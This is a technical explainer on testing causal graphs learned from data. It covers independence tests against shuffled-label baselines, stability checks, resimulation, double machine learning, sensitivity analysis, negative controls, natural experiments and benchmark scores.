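In a causal graph without hidden causes, each variable should be independent of everything it doesn't affect, once we condition on its direct causes. An analyst can list these independences and test them. For example, the false graph breakfast → glucose → diabetes implies that breakfast adds nothing to a prediction of diabetes once the glucose reading is known. Breakfast adds a great deal in the records, so this test would refute the graph.

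The analyst should test the graph's implied independences on rows that the discovery algorithm did not use. PC chose the edges to fit test results on the original rows, so repeating the tests on those rows would mostly give the same results. The tests can contradict the graph only if it leaves out some edges, because a graph with an arrow between every pair of variables implies no independences.

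Even the true graph will fail some tests, because no conditional independence test keeps its error rate at the chosen level for every possible distribution. Eulig and colleagues therefore compare the number of failures with a baseline:

1. Count the implied independences that the data contradict.
2. Shuffle the variable names on the graph, leaving the pattern of arrows alone, and count again. Repeat this many times.
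3. Calculate the p-value, which is the share of shuffled graphs with no more contradictions than the original.

A p-value above 0.05 in this test counts against the graph, because it means the graph does not fit the data significantly better than the same arrows with the variable names randomly shuffled.

The procedure also checks how many of the shuffled graphs are Markov equivalent to the original. If more than 5% are, the test is uninformative. This happens with the small graph of breakfast, diabetes, glucose and the alarm. The four names can be arranged in 24 ways, and 2 of these reproduce the original graph because swapping breakfast and diabetes leaves it unchanged. The p-value therefore cannot fall below 2/24, or 0.083, even with unlimited data.

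Eulig and colleagues tried the test on three real datasets with graphs that experts broadly accept or that follow from the system's design.

| Data | Variables | Arrows | Implied independences that failed | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proteins in immune cells | 11 | 19 | 8% | 0.031 |
| Fuel consumption of cars | 6 | 9 | 50% | 0.030 |
| Delays in cloud services | 39 | 40 | 22% | 0.00 |

All three graphs passed, including the car graph, even though half of its implied independences failed. The researchers also simulated experts who knew the arrows among some of the variables and guessed the rest. When the experts knew the arrows among 80% of the variables or fewer, their graphs failed on average, so the test can catch substantial errors.

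This test is less reliable for learned graphs. On the protein data, graphs from NOTEARS failed, with an average p-value of 0.55. Graphs from LiNGAM passed, with an average of 0.036, even though they differed from the accepted 19-edge graph by about 20 edges on average. Eulig and colleagues advise caution with learned graphs because the learning algorithm may already have used the independences that the test checks. In *Falsifying Causal Graphs With Outlier Events*, Orchard, Faller and Janzing (2026) found that the test passed most of the graphs that DirectLiNGAM had learned from the same simulated data used in the test.

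The test cannot distinguish between equivalent graphs, because they imply the same independences. Testing on new data can also miss hidden causes. When the data omitted the shared causes of skin ageing (S) and blood pressure (T), PC returned S → T ← D. The only independence this graph implies is between S and D, which are in fact independent, so the graph would pass the test on any number of new patients despite its false arrow from S to T.

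### Whether the graph survives small changes

The analyst can resample the rows, rerun the algorithm a few hundred times and record how often each arrow appears and in which direction, to find arrows that depend on a few rows. The analyst should also vary the significance threshold and try an algorithm with different assumptions, to find arrows that depend on one setting. In the heart-failure study, changing the algorithm reversed many of the arrows.

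The share of runs that contain an arrow is not the probability that the arrow is correct. With enough patients, the false arrow from S to T would appear in nearly every run.

*How PC-based Methods Err* (Faltenbacher, Wahl and colleagues, 2025) proposes a check that needs no extra tests. It compares the results of the independence tests PC ran with the independences its final graph implies. A mismatch means a test result was wrong or an assumption failed. In one example, a direct effect of X on Y cancels an indirect one, so PC finds X and Y independent, but its final graph still connects them through two other variables.

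A graph can also be wrong even when it is consistent with every test that PC ran. Take the chain X → Y → Z, where each effect is 0.2 and each noise term has variance 1. The correlation between X and Z is only 0.04. With 1,000 rows and a threshold of 0.01, the usual test fails to detect it about nine times in ten. PC then treats X and Z as independent and orients Y as a collider, X → Y ← Z. If Y is the outcome, the graph now shows Z as a cause of Y when it is an effect. Testing X and Z again given Y would expose the mistake, because they are independent given Y, whereas a collider would make them dependent.

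Another way to test a graph is to drop columns from the data rather than resample rows. In *Self-Compatibility* (2023), Faller, Vankadara and colleagues learn graphs from different subsets of the variables and look for contradictions, such as X → Y in one graph and Y → X in another. They tested this on 100 simulated datasets, using an algorithm that allows for hidden causes. Graphs with more contradictions tended to have more wrong edges, with a correlation of 0.52 after adjusting for how densely connected the true graph was. When they used the contradictions to choose between two settings of the algorithm, they picked the more accurate setting for 68 datasets and the less accurate one for 28.

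Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it. An algorithm that orders variables by an arbitrary rule, draws every arrow the order allows and adds a possible hidden cause to every pair would never contradict itself across subsets. Faller and colleagues also give no threshold for how much contradiction is too much. A confounder missing from the whole table is also missing from every subset, so it may not produce a contradiction.

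### Runs with a known answer

An analyst who simulates data from chosen equations knows the true graph and can count the errors. The test should cover the whole procedure, including the discovery algorithm, the predictive model, the feature ranking, and the measure of agreement.

Simulations can make causal discovery look easier than it is. In the chain X1 → X2 → X3, where each variable equals the previous one plus noise of variance 1, the variances are 1, 2 and 3, so sorting the columns by variance recovers the causal order. *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (2021) measured how often variance gives the right order for a cause and its effect in linear simulations with commonly used settings, and found average rates from 0.97 to 1.00. In a real table, the variances depend on the units, so an algorithm that exploits them may do well in simulations and badly in practice.

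Standardising the columns removes this clue but leaves another, because variables further down the causal order are often easier to predict from all the rest. *Better Simulations for Validating Causal Discovery* (2024) reports that this pattern is harder to prevent and that its strength varies with the simulator and the shape of the graph. A sensible precaution is to include two trivial baselines, one that sorts columns by variance and one that sorts them by predictability. If the discovery algorithm can't beat them, its score is weak evidence that it can find causes.

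*Resimulation* makes the simulated data more like the analyst's own. The analyst learns a graph from the real table, fits equations to it, generates a new table from those equations and runs the algorithm on the new table. The first graph is the true graph for the new table, so the analyst can check the second graph against it. Kummerfeld and Cooper, in *A New Method for Estimating Causal Model Learning Accuracy*, compared resimulation with a hybrid version that regenerates one variable at a time and keeps the real values of the others.

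They tested both versions on random graphs with 20 variables, where they could compare estimated with actual accuracy. When the true relationships were linear, the estimates were reasonable for edges but poor for directions. When the relationships were non-linear, both versions overestimated accuracy, for some measures by almost 0.4 on a 0-to-1 scale. The fitted equations were linear, so they generated the kind of data the algorithm handles best. The hybrid version, which keeps more of the real data, was much better at estimating how many directions were correct.

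Resimulation can also help to measure how much evidence a match with a feature ranking provides for an arrow in the learned graph. The analyst generates one set of tables from the learned graph and another from a rival graph in which a hidden cause replaces the arrow, then runs the whole procedure on both sets. Dividing the match rate in the first set by the match rate in the second gives an estimate of the likelihood ratio.

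A test against a "true" graph also depends on where that graph came from. In *CausalTime*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2023) generate realistic time series by fitting a neural network to real ones and keeping the links that a version of SHAP scores highest. They state that this step is not causal discovery and may not find the real causes. The generated data follow the resulting graph, so they can be used to compare discovery algorithms. But they would probably make a SHAP ranking look more accurate than it is, because the graph's links were selected using SHAP.

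*Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption* (2026) proposes tuning a discovery method on problems whose answers researchers can reliably establish, and requires researchers to state which family of problems they used. A reader could then judge whether a new table belongs to that family. The main limitation, which the paper acknowledges, is that many fields have few such problems.

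### Estimating the effect

The analyst can also try to estimate how much changing X would change T. *Double machine learning* does this with any predictive model. For the effect of ad spend on renewals in the subscription simulation, the steps are:

1. Train a model to predict ad spend from the possible confounders.
2. Train a model to predict renewal from the same variables.
3. Subtract each prediction from the actual value, then regress what is left of renewal on what is left of ad spend. The slope is the estimated average effect.

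If ad spend affects renewals, the part of ad spend that the confounders can't predict should still be associated with renewals. The predictions should come from models that were not trained on the rows they predict, so that overfitting doesn't distort the residuals. Dillon and colleagues correctly found no evidence of an association with renewals (p = 0.85).

The same method wrongly estimated that discounts had a large negative effect on renewals, because customers' unrecorded need for the product remained in the residuals of both variables.

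In the skin-ageing example, if the table includes all three shared causes, the leftovers of S and T are two unrelated noise terms and the slope is 0. If it includes none of them, the slope is 0.75.

The choice of control variables also matters. Dillon and colleagues point out that controlling for a customer's other interactions with the company would remove the part of the sales calls' effect that runs through those interactions. If the confounders predict X almost perfectly, too little independent variation in X remains to estimate its effect.

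### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

Sensitivity analysis asks how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain the estimated effect. For a linear regression of T on S, the largest bias that such a confounder could cause is

√( R²_T · R²_S / (1 − R²_S) ) × (spread of T) / (spread of S).

Here R²_S is the share of the variance in S left after accounting for the recorded features that the confounder explains. R²_T is the share of the variance in T left after accounting for S and the recorded features that the confounder explains. The two spreads are the standard deviations of S and T after these same adjustments.

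In the skin-ageing example with only D recorded, the spreads are √7 for T and √16 for S. A hidden variable could produce the whole estimate of 0.75 if both shares were 66%, or if they were 75% for S and 43% for T, which are the actual shares for the three missing causes combined.

For yes-or-no outcomes, analysts often use risk ratios. If a feature appears to double the risk of a disease, a confounder equally related to the feature and the disease would need a risk ratio of about 3.4 with each to account for the entire doubling.

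These figures become useful when the analyst compares them with the strength of known causes. If a hidden variable would have to be several times as strong as age or smoking to explain the whole effect, confounding alone is a less plausible explanation. The calculation can't show whether such a variable exists, and it doesn't cover other errors such as a reversed arrow.

### Negative controls

A *negative control* is a relationship that cannot be causal but that the suspected confounder would affect. If the analyst finds an association in a negative control, the method is detecting something other than the effect of interest.

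In the subscription simulation, the company sets the discount at renewal, so the discount can't have changed how much the customer used the product in the months before. Yet the equations imply a correlation of about −0.17 between the two, which would be easy to detect with 10,000 customers. It arises because customers who need the product less use it less and get larger discounts. Even an analyst who didn't know about product need could infer from this correlation that customers with large discounts already differed from other customers before they got the discount.

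With real data, the analyst would also have to consider whether sales staff had looked at usage when they set the discount. If they had, usage would be a confounder, and the analyst could adjust for it.

A negative control can also replace the cause. For example, a discount offered after a customer has decided whether to renew can't have influenced that decision, so any association between the two must come from something else. A negative control that shows no association is only weak evidence against confounding, since a confounder may affect renewals without affecting the control.

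### Experiments and natural experiments

A randomised experiment can settle questions that no amount of observational data can, such as the direction of the arrow between the blood marker and the disease. If the marker causes the disease, a trial of the marker-lowering drug with about 60 patients in each group would have a 90% chance of detecting the 0.6 drop in severity.

The experiment estimates the total effect, so it doesn't show whether the arrow is direct. Its result can also be misleading if the drug does more than lower the marker, if many patients stop taking it, or if the participants differ from the people the analyst wants to apply the result to.

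Where an experiment is impossible, Dillon and colleagues suggest looking for partial randomness in how people came to be treated:

- An *instrumental variable* nudges some people towards the treatment. A company might email a random half of its customers about a new feature. The email must affect renewals only by getting customers to use the feature.
- *Difference-in-differences* compares groups that received a treatment at different times. It assumes that the groups would otherwise have changed in parallel.
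- *Regression discontinuity* uses a sharp cut-off. If customers qualify for a benefit at $5,000 of revenue a month, those just above and just below should be similar, unless customers can control which side they fall on.

An accidental fault can also test the graph. Orchard and colleagues use the principle that weak outliers rarely cause strong ones. Suppose a graph contains A → B, with no other arrows into B, and a fault occurs in a variable other than B. That day, A takes a value as extreme as it normally reaches one day in 10, while B takes a value as extreme as it normally reaches one day in 10,000. If the graph were right, a jump in rarity of that size would typically have a probability of at most 1 in 1,000, so a single row of data can be strong evidence against the graph. The analyst has to know where the fault began, or at least how many variables it could have started in. The simplest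 version of the test also assumes that the true graph never connects two variables by more than one path.

Researchers applied their tests to a cloud application. Its map of services, with the arrows reversed, had often been used as its causal graph. This graph did better than random in the permutation test in every traffic scenario, but the outlier tests rejected it for almost all the faults under heavy traffic. They also tested a laboratory device that measures light, whose causal graph is much better understood. There, the simplest outlier test rejected the graph no more often than expected by chance.

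### Scoring a graph on interventions it has not seen

If researchers have intervened on many variables, they can hold some interventions back and check whether the graph predicts their results. *SCOUT* and *PACER*, two discovery methods from 2026, use this approach on experiments that switch off individual genes. Because *SCOUT* had no true graph of its 61 genes to compare with, it trained on 90% of the data and measured the probability the fitted model assigned to the rest.

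*PACER* (2026) also uses two measures from the CausalBench benchmark. For each arrow a method draws from A to B, the first measures how far the distribution of B shifts when experimenters intervene on A. The second, the false omission rate, is the share of unconnected pairs in which intervening on one variable did affect the other.

The analyst should hold out whole interventions from training rather than random rows. If some rows from an experiment on gene A are in the training data, a model can learn the result from them even if its graph is wrong. A good average score across all variables can also hide a wrong arrow into the outcome of interest. To test a claim that X causes T, the analyst should score the model's predictions of T in experiments that set X, and compare that score with the score from predicting no change in T.

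Published benchmarks give some idea of how much to trust a learned graph before running any of these tests. *CausalArena* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran 18 discovery methods on 1,200 simulated systems and 13 real tables. The F1 scores below show how well three of those methods recovered directed arrows from observational data. All three are neural networks that had already been trained on other causal systems.

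| Method | Random equations | Everyday processes | Scientific formulas | Real tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FoundCause | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| TabCausal | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| CDFM | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.39 |

The method that did best on the simulations did much worse on real data. Even the top score of 0.39 is low. A method whose precision and recall were both 0.39 would get about six in ten of its arrows wrong and miss about six in ten of the real ones.

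PC scored 0.31, 0.33 and 0.22 on the three kinds of simulation, against 0.28, 0.25 and 0.20 for a control that orders the variables randomly and runs regressions. PC made far fewer errors in total, and a score for directed arrows may penalise it for edges it leaves undirected. Even so, an arrow in a PC graph is only a hypothesis to test.

Interventional data helped some methods but not all. When the researchers replaced 200 of the 1,000 rows with interventional ones, TabCausal's score on the scientific formulas rose from 0.47 to 0.53, while IGSP's fell from 0.21 to 0.16. The scores on real tables measure agreement with published graphs, which experts or earlier experiments suggested but nobody has independently verified. These scores are therefore less direct evidence than predictions of held-out interventions.

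### Matching the test to the claim

An analyst rarely needs every test. The table gives the weakest test that bears on each claim in an arrow X → T.

| Claim | Weakest test that bears on it | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Adjacency | A conditional independence test on fresh rows that can detect non-linear association | Direction and hidden causes |
| Direction | Reliable dates, or an implied independence that would change if the arrow were reversed | Hidden causes |
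| No hidden common cause | A negative control | Confounders that don't affect the control |
| Size of effect | An estimate adjusted for confounders, with a sensitivity analysis | Confounders stronger than the analysis allows for |

A sound randomised experiment on X can address the last three claims together, for the total effect.

Researchers who have only a SHAP or decision-tree comparison can still report it, but should avoid "validated", "confirmed" and "causal drivers". If the variables with arrows into the outcome also rank highest by plain correlation, they could write: "The three variables with arrows into the outcome ranked highest both in a predictive model trained on the same data and by plain correlation. This suggests that they are useful for predicting the outcome. It does not show which way the arrows run, whether an unmeasured variable explains the associations, or what would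 happen if someone changed one of the three. We fixed the outcome as a sink before the search, so the data did not determine the direction of its arrows." Researchers who imposed no such restriction would leave out the last sentence.
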